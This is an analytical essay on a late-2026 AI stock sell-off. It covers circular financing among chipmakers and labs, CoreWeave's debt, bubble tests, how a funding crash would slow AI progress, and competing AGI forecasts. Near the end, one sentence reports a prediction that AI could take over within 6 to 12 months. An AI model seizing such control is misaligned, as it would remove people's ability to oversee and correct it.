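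Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for personal reasons in November, and the company soon rehired him. Its shares rallied when he returned, then fell 6% on 24 November, so his absence can't have been the main problem. Nvidia also faced new export controls and a Senate inquiry into the suspected diversion of its chips. On 4 December its shares fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, so some of that day's loss probably had nothing to do with OpenAI.

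### How circular financing spreads losses

In circular financing, suppliers fund their own customers. The buyers in Anthropic's private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. All of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, or supply the companies that do. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. Amazon and Google, which rent computing capacity to Anthropic, own 14.7% and 13.7% of it.

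Suppose a chipmaker owns $10 billion of a laboratory's shares. The laboratory pays a neocloud $10 billion a year to rent chips, which the neocloud borrowed $20 billion to buy from the same chipmaker. If the laboratory's customers spend less than the laboratory hoped and it halves its rental payments, the neocloud loses $5 billion a year in revenue and may miss its debt payments, in which case its lenders lose money. The chipmaker loses the neocloud's next order, and its shares in the laboratory are worth less. The companies all depended on the laboratory's customers, even though each seemed to have its own source of income.

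How much one company's failure would hurt another depends on the size of the financial link between them. Nvidia made over $120 billion of profit last year, so it could lose its whole $10 billion stake in Anthropic and remain very profitable. A neocloud that has borrowed heavily against one customer's contract could go bankrupt if that customer stopped paying. The European Central Bank warned that AI-related debt is opaque, and that AI companies' commitments to each other and stakes in each other make it even harder to tell who would bear the losses.

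OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so investors who worried about it on 4 December sold shares in companies linked to it. SoftBank, a major backer, fell by as much as 10%. Oracle dropped to its lowest price in more than three years, and CoreWeave also fell sharply, according to Xinhua.

Shares in the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom fell 8% and 7.8%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*. Investors may have feared weaker demand across the industry, or that OpenAI would be unable to pay for the capacity it had ordered. OpenAI may have been losing customers to rivals such as Anthropic, but that alone would have left the industry needing about as many chips as before.

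### CoreWeave's bonds

CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of about 9.7%. By mid-October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By 25 November a similar bond due in October 2031 had fallen to 74 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price would receive 9.75 cents a year and a full dollar at the end, a yield of almost 18%, if CoreWeave paid.

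The fall in the price of CoreWeave's bonds makes new unsecured borrowing very expensive for the company, though it doesn't change what CoreWeave pays on bonds it has already sold. CoreWeave needs to borrow. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $23.6 billion on capex, while its operations brought in $5.6 billion, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). It had $46.8 billion of debt at the end of September, and its third-quarter interest bill was $846 million, about four times its operating income.

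Investors can also buy insurance against a default, called a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly premium, which traders quote in hundredths of a percentage point (basis points). For a premium s, a rough estimate of the chance of default within five years is

P = 1 − e^(−5s / (1 − R))

where R is the share of their money that lenders recover after a default. Analysts usually assume 40%. The premiums below come from *KI-Schulden* (2026), an article on Aktiencheck.

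| Company | Premium, late November | Yearly cost of insuring $1 million | Chance of default in five years, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,314 | $131,400 | 67% |
| SoftBank | 501 | $50,100 | 34% |
| Oracle | 356 | $35,600 | 26% |
| Alphabet | 94 | $9,400 | 8% |

These chances are probably too high, because sellers of insurance charge for taking the risk as well as for the average loss. So few people trade these contracts that a handful of deals can move the price. On the betting site Polymarket, traders put the chance of a CoreWeave bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%, which is lower than the insurance prices imply, even allowing for the shorter period. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, and it clearly shows that lenders see CoreWeave as far riskier than Alphabet.

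In early December CoreWeave could still borrow $4.35 billion for six years at only about 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate. *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, also on Aktiencheck, explains that the loan is secured on chips that serve a contract with Meta. The lenders were relying on Meta to pay its bills, so the loan shows that they would still finance AI computing for a financially strong customer.

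### How much are AI companies borrowing?

Published totals for AI borrowing differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they cover different borrowers and kinds of debt. Most of the estimates here come from UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026), which relays a CNBC report from early November. Estimates by the bond investor PIMCO are in *KI-Schulden*.

| Estimate | Period | Amount | What it includes |
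|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2026, to early November | $296bn | Debt issued by hyperscalers |
| PIMCO | 2026 | About $250bn | Bonds the largest AI companies plan to sell |
| PIMCO | 2026 | $300bn–$570bn | Borrowing by the whole sector |
| Goldman Sachs | 2027 | $440bn | Debt issued by hyperscalers |
| Goldman Sachs | 2027 | $300bn | Borrowing for individual projects |
| Bank of America | 2027 | $685bn | AI-related debt, public and private |

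Goldman's two forecasts for 2027 add up to $740 billion, reasonably close to Bank of America's $685 billion. Bank of America expects a 31% increase from 2026, so its 2026 figure must be about $523 billion. The bank forecasts a fall to $531 billion in 2028.

Lenders kept lending during the sell-off. Goldman counted five AI-related bond sales, worth $67 billion, between 29 October and early November. OpenAI is still trying to raise money, but has lowered its target from at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

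### Was it a bubble?

Economists usually call an asset's price a bubble when it is higher than the expected future cash flows can justify and buyers pay it because they expect to sell to someone else for more. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write the price as P = F + B, where F is the value of the cash flows and B is the bubble. People often use the word more loosely, for any rapid rise in prices.

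Buyers can rationally pay for B if it grows fast enough. Suppose they want a 10% return and think there is a one in five chance each year that the bubble bursts and B falls to zero. B then has to grow by 37.5% in every year it survives, because 1.10 / 0.80 = 1.375. This is one reason to look for bubbles in prices that rise faster and faster.

Nobody can observe F, the fundamental value. If Nvidia's price looks too high to an analyst, either investors are wrong or the analyst has underestimated Nvidia's future profits. Any test for a bubble therefore also tests the analyst's profit forecast.

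Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You avoided estimating F in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more within the next two years, and 21 of the 40 booms were followed by one. A boom this large therefore makes a crash much more likely, but average returns after the 40 booms were not unusually low, so selling every time would not have made investors richer on average.

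This test gives an unclear answer for AI. Nvidia was worth roughly $3 trillion two years before its October peak of $5.7 trillion, so it hadn't quite doubled. It had easily met that condition in 2024, after a much faster rise, but anyone who sold then missed the gains that followed. Nvidia was 34% below its record on 1 December and roughly 40% below on 4 December, which put it at about the study's threshold for a crash, while the Nasdaq's fall was far short of that threshold.

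The study also covers whole industries, and "AI shares" could mean chipmakers, cloud companies or both. With only 40 cases, the crash rate of about 53% has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points, or more if several of the booms happened at the same time and had a common cause.

Wang and Chen prefer to judge each part of the AI industry separately. They first work out how far a company depends on AI, then compare its price with its expected cash flows. They also check whether the price has been rising explosively, how much hype surrounds the company, how many new shares it is selling, and whether its capex can pay for itself. They call something a bubble only when several of these signs agree. In May 2026 they saw bubble-like pricing in private AI laboratories, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, but thought the largest public infrastructure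 companies had substantial support from real revenue and high margins.

Each check has a weakness. Cash-flow estimates depend on their assumptions, an explosive price doesn't prove that buyers are irrational, and hype doesn't measure value. The paper is mainly a review and a proposal for how to do such a study, so its conclusion relies heavily on its two authors' judgment.

The market's fall only partly matched that verdict. CoreWeave, which borrowed heavily to build data centres, was 70% below its May high by 20 November. But Nvidia, which had the strongest earnings in the industry, also lost more than a third of its value. Anthropic belonged to one of the groups judged most inflated, but by 1 December its shares were a third above their offer price. Either Anthropic had better prospects than that judgement allowed for, or this part of the bubble hadn't burst.

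### The start of a collapse, or an overreaction?

The fall is poor evidence that AI stopped improving. On 20 November, the day the Nasdaq fell 5.28%, METR published its finding that the best models can complete week-long tasks. The only news that might suggest a slowdown in capability is the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. A model can sell badly because its rivals are better or cheaper, so this doesn't show that the whole field slowed.

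Investors did change how much they would pay for future AI profits and how much they charged weaker companies to borrow. On 1 December the S&P 500 was still up about 8% for the year, but it traded at about 17 times expected earnings, the lowest ratio since 2023. Earnings forecasts must therefore have risen faster than share prices.

BlackRock treated the fall as a chance to buy and raised its recommendation for American shares. Other investors also seemed willing to buy, since they ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were available. But investors often order more than they want in a popular share sale, because they expect to receive only a fraction of their order.

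Sceptics expect much larger losses. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026) calls the plunge "a good beginning". A low price relative to earnings would not reassure them, because many of those earnings come from AI spending. If a chipmaker's shares cost $170 and investors expect it to earn $10 a share, the shares look cheap at 17 times earnings. If its customers then cut their orders and it earns only $6 a share, the same price is about 28 times earnings.

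That seems the right worry about chipmakers, and share prices can't show in advance whether it is justified. By early December the hyperscalers had not made cuts on that scale, and lenders were still financing data centres. The sceptics could still be right, but only if AI spending falls, and so far it hasn't.

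## Would AI progress slow if the investment failed?

A fall in AI spending would affect investors long before it affected researchers, because laboratories would still have the chips they had installed and builders would finish many of the data centres they had started. How much progress then slowed would depend on how long spending stayed low and why it had fallen.

### Four combinations of progress and profit

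Investors can do well or badly whether progress is fast or slow.

| | Good returns | Poor returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | The best model stays ahead long enough to charge more for it | Rivals match each model quickly and prices collapse |
| Slow progress | Companies spend little on new models and keep selling old ones | Companies have built for customers who never come |

Fast progress is profitable when one laboratory is clearly ahead, or when chips are too scarce for rivals to serve every customer. It can ruin investors if several laboratories improve at the same speed. *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility*, in the online magazine Persuasion, describes the leading models as very similar and reports that laboratories were offering discounts of up to 75% in the summer of 2026. After a 75% cut, a laboratory has to sell four times as much to bring in the same revenue, and pay for the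 chips to serve those extra sales.

Faster progress can increase losses because each model has less time to earn back its cost. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until a rival matches it. The laboratory makes $5 billion if the rival takes 15 months and loses $4 billion if the rival takes six.

Language models could be a quick path to AGI and still be a bubble. If five laboratories reached AGI within months of each other, competition could eliminate most of the profit, and anyone who had lent money to a sixth might lose all of it. The essay *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* claims that there would certainly be no bubble if language models were a quick path to AGI, even though it accepts that AI could transform the economy while its makers fail to capture the value.

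Slow progress can be profitable, as it has been with phones. Apple held over $250 billion in cash in 2017, which a commenter on Todd's newsletter takes as a sign that it had no good way to invest the money. An AI company in the same position could train new models less often and spread the cost of each over more years of sales. It would need something besides the model to keep its customers, because free models would have time to catch up. NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026) predicts that AI makers will become something like electricity or telephone companies, and that businesses that use AI well will become the better investment.

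Slow progress is worst for investors when they have built for fast progress, since only very capable AI seems likely to bring in enough revenue to pay for the planned data centres. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) warns that data centres and chips could become stranded assets, losing their value long before their owners expected.

The effect on research would differ too. After a price war, customers would still want AI, so somebody would probably buy the bankrupt companies' chips and keep them running. After a technical stall, fewer buyers would want the chips.

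### How a funding halt would reach the laboratories

Five technology companies will spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure this year, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon signalled more spending when they reported their third-quarter results, according to *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (TechCentral.ie).

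If investment stopped, companies would probably cancel the projects they hadn't started and finish many of those already under way. Suppose a campus costs $41 billion and its owner has already spent $30 billion. Finishing it makes sense if it can earn a fair return on the remaining $11 billion, even if it will never earn back the full $41 billion. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so new capacity would keep arriving for a while after orders stopped.

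If the investment failed, laboratories would have to ration their chips. Serving customers earns money immediately, while a training run earns it months later, if at all, so a laboratory short of cash would probably keep serving customers and postpone its largest training runs. It would also run fewer experiments, which would slow the search for better algorithms.

Staff cuts would slow progress somewhat further. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to their model, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth rate of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% if hiring continues as before, and by 50% if hiring slows in proportion. Layoffs would slow progress more than reduced hiring would, but people who lose their jobs could take their skills to other companies. Huxiu's study of 914 AI companies, *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫*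 (2026), found that 29% of the founders of robotics and other "embodied AI" companies in China came from companies in an earlier AI boom, mainly makers of self-driving cars.

Some researchers would benefit from a halt. If large laboratories cancelled their training runs, the price of renting chips would fall, and universities and small companies could run experiments that had been too expensive. This advantage would last only until the chips wore out.

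### What would keep running

*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released by Epoch AI in January 2026, puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. If each H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and manages 30% of that in practice, together they would perform 4.5 × 10^21 a second. At that rate, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 31 hours and complete a run of 10^29 FLOP, the size Epoch AI forecast for 2030, in about eight and a half months.

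Nobody could really do this, because the chips are scattered across many sites and most are busy. But it shows that during a short halt, a laboratory would be limited by its money to rent a larger share of the world's chips, not by how many chips exist.

That share could grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled. A laboratory that still had cash could keep expanding for some time by taking a larger share, even if the total stopped growing.

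Trained models and published methods would survive as well. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it after its maker goes bankrupt.

Google and Microsoft could also pay for research from their other profits. Todd made this point when he first wrote that AI shares might crash, but he finds it less convincing now that hyperscalers spend much more relative to their revenue and borrow more of it. A crash could also hurt their other businesses. The economist Paul Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, argues that a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, with a painfully slow recovery. Companies usually cut advertising in a recession, and Google and Meta depend on advertising.

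Governments might keep funding AI if private investors stopped. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long term from a crash in AI. According to Huxiu, state funds and local industry funds already supply much of the money for AI in China. But Chinese laboratories have far fewer advanced chips than American laboratories do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 105,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A Chinese state programme could keep research going, but it would struggle to maintain the recent pace by itself.

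### What happened after earlier crashes

British railway investment peaked at 6.7% of national income in the 1840s, according to an opinion column in The Indian Express (2026). That is nearly twice the average share of GDP that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for American data centres, though a peak is always higher than an average. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850.

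Companies nevertheless kept building the lines they had planned. Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway in 1845, 6,000 in 1850 and 9,000 in 1860. The network grew by roughly 700 miles a year during the crash and 300 a year in the decade after it. Eventually, 90% of the lines from the boom became part of the British rail system.

People most often compare AI with the dot-com boom. Even Sam Altman has done so, according to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and more than half of the public dot-com companies had failed by 2004. The fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground, and the surplus capacity made internet services cheaper, which helped companies such as Amazon. The technology does not seem to have paused, since people used the internet more every year while investors were losing trillions of dollars.

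An earlier crash in AI itself did far more damage to research. In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems (programs that applied rules taken from human specialists) and special computers called Lisp machines to run them. Then cheaper general-purpose computers replaced the Lisp machines, governments cut research funding, and expert-system companies failed. According to Huxiu, attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy that year. A buyer later paid about $535,000 for its assets, and shareholders got nothing.

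Huxiu considers this the only true AI winter, though historians usually count an earlier one in the 1970s. Judging by the conference, it lasted at least seven years. Some research continued on a smaller scale. In 1997, a computer beat the world chess champion, and two researchers published the LSTM.

Investors have since abandoned parts of AI, but not the whole field. Private investment in AI fell 28% between 2021 and 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that decline. Over the same two years, funding for self-driving cars fell 85%, from $11.1 billion to $1.7 billion. Self-driving funding then reached $18.7 billion in the first 11 months of 2026. Waymo, which Alphabet supported through the downturn, has received 68% of the money since 2024.

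How quickly a technology recovers from a crash seems to depend more on why investors pulled out than on how much they lost. Dot-com investors had overpaid for something people wanted, so the technology recovered quickly. Expert systems had disappointed many of their users in the 1980s, so buyers had little reason to come back. A crash after a price war between companies with good AI models would resemble the dot-com crash, while one after a technical stall would look more like the collapse of expert systems.

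### Why chips are a poorer inheritance than rails

The investor Ruchir Sharma expects damage from an AI crash to be "severe but not permanent", with AI still moving forward, according to The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026). Railways and the internet also kept advancing after their crashes, partly because their equipment lasted so long. A fibre-optic cable can sit unused for years and still be useful, but an AI chip lasts about four to six years and quickly falls behind newer ones.

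According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar in late 2025 as the H100, which had dominated sales two years earlier. At the average rate of improvement since 2023, new chips would offer 7.3 times as much performance per dollar after five years.

Chips would probably lose value more slowly in a crash, because chipmakers that lost many of their customers would have less money to develop the better chips that make old ones obsolete. The buildings and power supply, about a third of the cost of a campus, would outlast the chips.

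After a halt of two or three years, laboratories would still have plenty of useful hardware. After seven years, most of the chips from the boom would be worn out or too expensive to run, and a recovery would have to begin by replacing them.

### Three years at half the spending

We can roughly estimate the delay from how long the stock of AI computing power would take to grow tenfold from its level at the end of 2026. Let the computing power of all AI chips sold in 2026 be 1. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in earlier years would add up to 0.67, so the stock at the end of 2026 would be 1.67. Ten times that stock is 16.7.

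Assume that chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, and that companies install chips as soon as they buy them and never retire old ones. On the present trend, sales of 2.5 in 2027 and 6.25 in 2028 raise the stock to 10.4 by the end of 2028. It reaches 16.7 about 2.4 years after the end of 2026.

If spending falls to half its 2026 level for three years, companies buy 0.5 × 1.49, or 0.75, in 2027, 1.11 in 2028 and 1.65 in 2029, so the stock is only 5.2 at the end of 2029. If spending returns to its 2026 level in 2030 and then grows as before, the stock reaches 16.7 after 4.5 years.

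| Spending on chips after 2026 | Time to ten times the stock | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing on trend | 2.4 years | None |
| Half the trend level for three years, then back on trend | 3.1 years | 8 months |
| Half the 2026 level for three years, back to that level in 2030, then growing as before | 4.5 years | 2.1 years |
| Half the 2026 level with no recovery | 6 years | 3.6 years |

The length of the delay depends heavily on whether spending falls to half of its projected level or half of this year's level. Spending has been growing by about two-thirds a year, so half of what companies would have spent in 2029 is still more than twice what they spent in 2026. Half of this year's level would be about $414 billion a year for the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total.

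Retiring chips after five years adds at most about four months to these delays. The calculation also applies the cut in deliveries immediately, but projects under construction would postpone most of the effect until about 2028.

The effect on capability is less certain. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of a laboratory's compute. With spending at half the 2026 level, the world's stock of chips would grow 3.1-fold in three years instead of 15.6-fold, which is 41% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If a laboratory's compute grew in line with that stock, a time horizon that had doubled every four months would double about every ten months. Starting from a week of work, it would still reach about three months by the end of 2029, compared with about ten years on the old trend.

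If each increase in compute helps less than the one before, the slowdown in OpenAI's planned compute delays the one-week horizon by seven years, compared with two in the main forecast. The best models METR has tested already have horizons of about a week, well ahead of both forecasts, which makes the pessimistic version doubtful.

### Would an AI winter delay AGI?

The commenter on Todd's newsletter argued that a crash would slow AI far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. AI has improved because of exponential gains in compute and algorithms, which came from growth in investment and the number of researchers. A crash would interrupt that growth.

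Laboratories could still grow on their own profits, but slowly. *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that a laboratory without outside investors would have to concentrate on what customers will pay for now, such as a replacement for Google search or a customer service chatbot. Work on a superhuman programmer would get less attention.

Building data centers could be much slower if AI companies had to fund it from profits instead of investors' money. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was 11% of revenue, equivalent to about $7 billion a year. At that rate, paying for a single one-gigawatt campus would take between five and six years. By comparison, the original shares in its November listing alone raised $81.3 billion.

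Todd replied that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut capital spending now, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have attracted new investment. The commenter now thinks it less likely that falling investment and weaker progress would keep reinforcing each other in a crash.

Researchers could also use the models they already have. An AI that can do a week's worth of programming can help them make old chips run faster and test cheaper training methods. Businesses have barely begun to reorganise their work around such models, so AI could become much more useful even if the best models stopped improving. Without money for ever larger training runs, some researchers might look harder for ways to give models the abilities that sceptics think they will never gain by getting larger, such as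 learning on the job.

How much progress would slow probably depends on what AGI still requires. If it mainly requires more compute, a three-year fall in spending might delay AGI by about as long as the table suggests. If it requires a new idea, the number of researchers who keep working on the problem could matter more than the number of chips. An AI winter as long as the one in the 1980s would seriously harm progress in either case, because most of today's chips would be gone and many of the people would have moved to other work.

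### How slower progress could stop the funding

A slowdown in progress could also come first and cause the crash. *The prospect of an AI winter* lists scaling "hitting a wall" among the more likely causes of an AI winter. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who sees "a clear possibility" of such a wall and thinks it could cause a financial crash.

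Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will fund the buildout one tenfold step at a time. If so, they could react quickly to poor results. If a model cost ten times as much as its predecessor and sold no better, they would have little reason to fund another tenfold increase, even if the older model was still profitable.

Share prices could fall a long way if AI merely improved more slowly than investors expected. The S&P 500 has gained nearly $33 trillion in market value since ChatGPT appeared, mostly in companies whose future depends on AI, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Investors paid those prices because they assumed AI would keep growing very fast for years.

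A deliberate slowdown could have the same effect, because a shareholder who expected a much better model next year loses money whether the laboratory can't build it or chooses to wait. NDTV's article appeared after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that companies needed more time to make their models safe.

Less funding would then slow progress further, which could reduce funding again. Data centres already under construction might break this cycle, because a good model trained in one of them could bring investors back. But they could also deepen the crash. Chips ordered during the boom would arrive when demand was weak, lower the price of renting chips and bankrupt more of the companies that had borrowed to buy them. The surplus of fibre-optic cable did much the same to telecom companies after 2000.

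## What do forecasters expect?

Median dates for AGI range from 2027 to the next century. Only some forecasts account for the possibility of a funding crash or a deliberate pause.

### The main forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts the earliest dates of any well-known group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved those dates earlier on 10 November in response to METR's report on Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The website Metaculus combines the forecasts of anyone who takes part. The AI Impacts survey is the one that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023.

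| Forecaster | Date | What they forecast | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
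| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system, by the site's criteria | None | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of FRI's panel agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | Most of FRI's panel agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
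| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Full automation of labor | Science continues without major disruption | 2116 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, they see a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

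These experts expect AI to keep advancing in the meantime. They give a 70% chance that by 2040 it will matter at least as much as electricity did.

### Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030

In 2025 FRI asked its panel about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but not transformative. The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), which leaves 49% for moderate.

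In *Introducing LEAP*, FRI first presented these numbers as the probabilities of the scenarios, and a reader objected. The question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. An expert who was certain of moderate progress could answer 23% for rapid because they expected that share of panelists to choose it anyway. Another could give the same answer because they saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist would choose rapid.

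Experts leaned towards the middle scenario and thought slow progress slightly more likely to win votes than rapid progress. The 23% for rapid progress is not the chance that AI will do everything in that scenario.

### Why the dates are decades apart

Forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general AI", and in July its median forecast was August 2028, four years before the site's date for the stronger version.

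FRI's experts expect AGI much later than the AI Futures Project does, and a stricter definition can't explain the gap. FRI's AGI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project's second target is harder, since it requires beating the top experts, yet the project expects AI to reach it decades before FRI's experts expect AGI.

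FRI also requires that the system be on sale, that it cost no more than five times as much as a person, and that most of the panel agree it qualifies. These requirements could plausibly add a few years. The cost limit probably adds little, since if prices fall ninefold a year, a system that costs 45 times as much as a person would meet the limit a year later.

Most of the gap therefore seems to be about evidence. Experts disagree widely even when the target is fixed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that the median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less.

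The date of each forecast also matters, because FRI's survey closed on 11 May, six months before the METR report that led the AI Futures Project to change its view.

### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described a simple way to date an "automated coder", an AI so good that a laboratory would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI. They estimate how many times faster AI makes programming today, u, and how many times faster an automated coder would make it, U. They then assume that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals:

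months to wait = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. These estimates imply 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The other rows each change one of his estimates.

| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
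| 2× | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | May 2029 |

The figure of 4 is the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey. The figure of 1.2 is the top of a range that METR measured, though METR thought its result was biased downward. These differing estimates of the present are enough to produce the 20-month gap.

The November update is about the automated researcher, a harder target. One method keeps only the simulated futures from the group's full model in which AI has already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, the figure the group derives from METR's report. The median date in those futures is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Most of these estimates depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

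Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Such a surprising result is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose METR would report it 80% of the time if it were true and 15% of the time if it weren't. Starting from 4%, the report should raise the probability to

0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 18%

The 80% and 15% are made up, and the model's 4% is not fully reliable. But a forecaster who accepts METR's estimate as true, as the filtered model does, will predict dates that are too early if METR has overestimated.

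In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless people slow development, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, went further than most and predicted that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

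### A sceptical forecast from real work

Naam makes the best recent argument for later dates. He points out that influential forecasts predict that by next year AI will do tasks that would take people years, but the agents inside OpenAI and Google succeed reliably only on tasks of a few minutes.

His objection can be used to estimate roughly when AI could complete a year of human work, about 2,000 hours. METR's one-week horizon would need to double 5.6 times, which would take until autumn 2028 at four months per doubling. The 80% horizon at OpenAI was about 16 minutes in October and would need 13 doublings, which would take until early 2031 at the same pace.

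So the lower starting point and stricter success rate add only two or three years, and the pace matters far more. Between March and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon seems to have risen only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling every year and a half to two years. At that pace, thirteen doublings would take until between 2046 and 2052, about when FRI's panel expects AGI.

That date depends on seven months of data and on a number that is very sensitive to impossible requests, so it could easily be wrong by decades. But it shows how two people can reasonably draw different forecasts from the same year of progress. Someone who expects reliability on messy work to catch up with benchmark scores might say 2028, while someone who extrapolates the recent pace of reliability might say 2050.

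### Which forecasts assume that funding continues?

Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A shortage of money isn't a technical limit, so the forecast dates effectively assume that investment continues. That assumption makes little difference to a forecast for 2027, because laboratories already have many of the chips they will use. It matters much more if the automated researcher arrives later than forecast.

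The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and Metaculus don't tell forecasters to assume continued funding, so each forecaster has to allow for a possible crash. In FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists attribute high valuations and the rapid construction of data centres to a bubble.

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2032 a 60% chance if funding continues and a 30% chance if it collapses, and thinks a collapse has a one in three chance. Their overall forecast is 50%, but with the same beliefs they could publish 60% if the question assumed that funding continues.

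Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks 2028 to 2032 could be the decisive period for AGI. He argues in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) that by 2032 the AI industry will have taken most of the chips, electricity and technical staff it can get from the rest of the economy, and that training the next model might cost $1 trillion. He expects slower progress after that if AGI hasn't arrived. A forecaster who accepts this could consistently think that AGI is quite likely by 2032 but may take decades if it hasn't been reached by then.

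### How forecasts swung in 2025 and 2026

The median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 2070 in 2020, according to Sarma and colleagues. By the start of 2025 it was July 2031. A year later it was November 2033, and by July 2026 it was October 2032.

Wiblin gives several reasons for the reversal in 2025, though he isn't very confident in his explanation. Forecasters had hoped that training reasoning models on mathematics and programming would make them better at everything else, but the models still couldn't reliably book a flight. The AI Futures Project also found that its forecasting model had left out how much harder AI research gets as the easy ideas run out. Correcting this added one to two years to its forecast.

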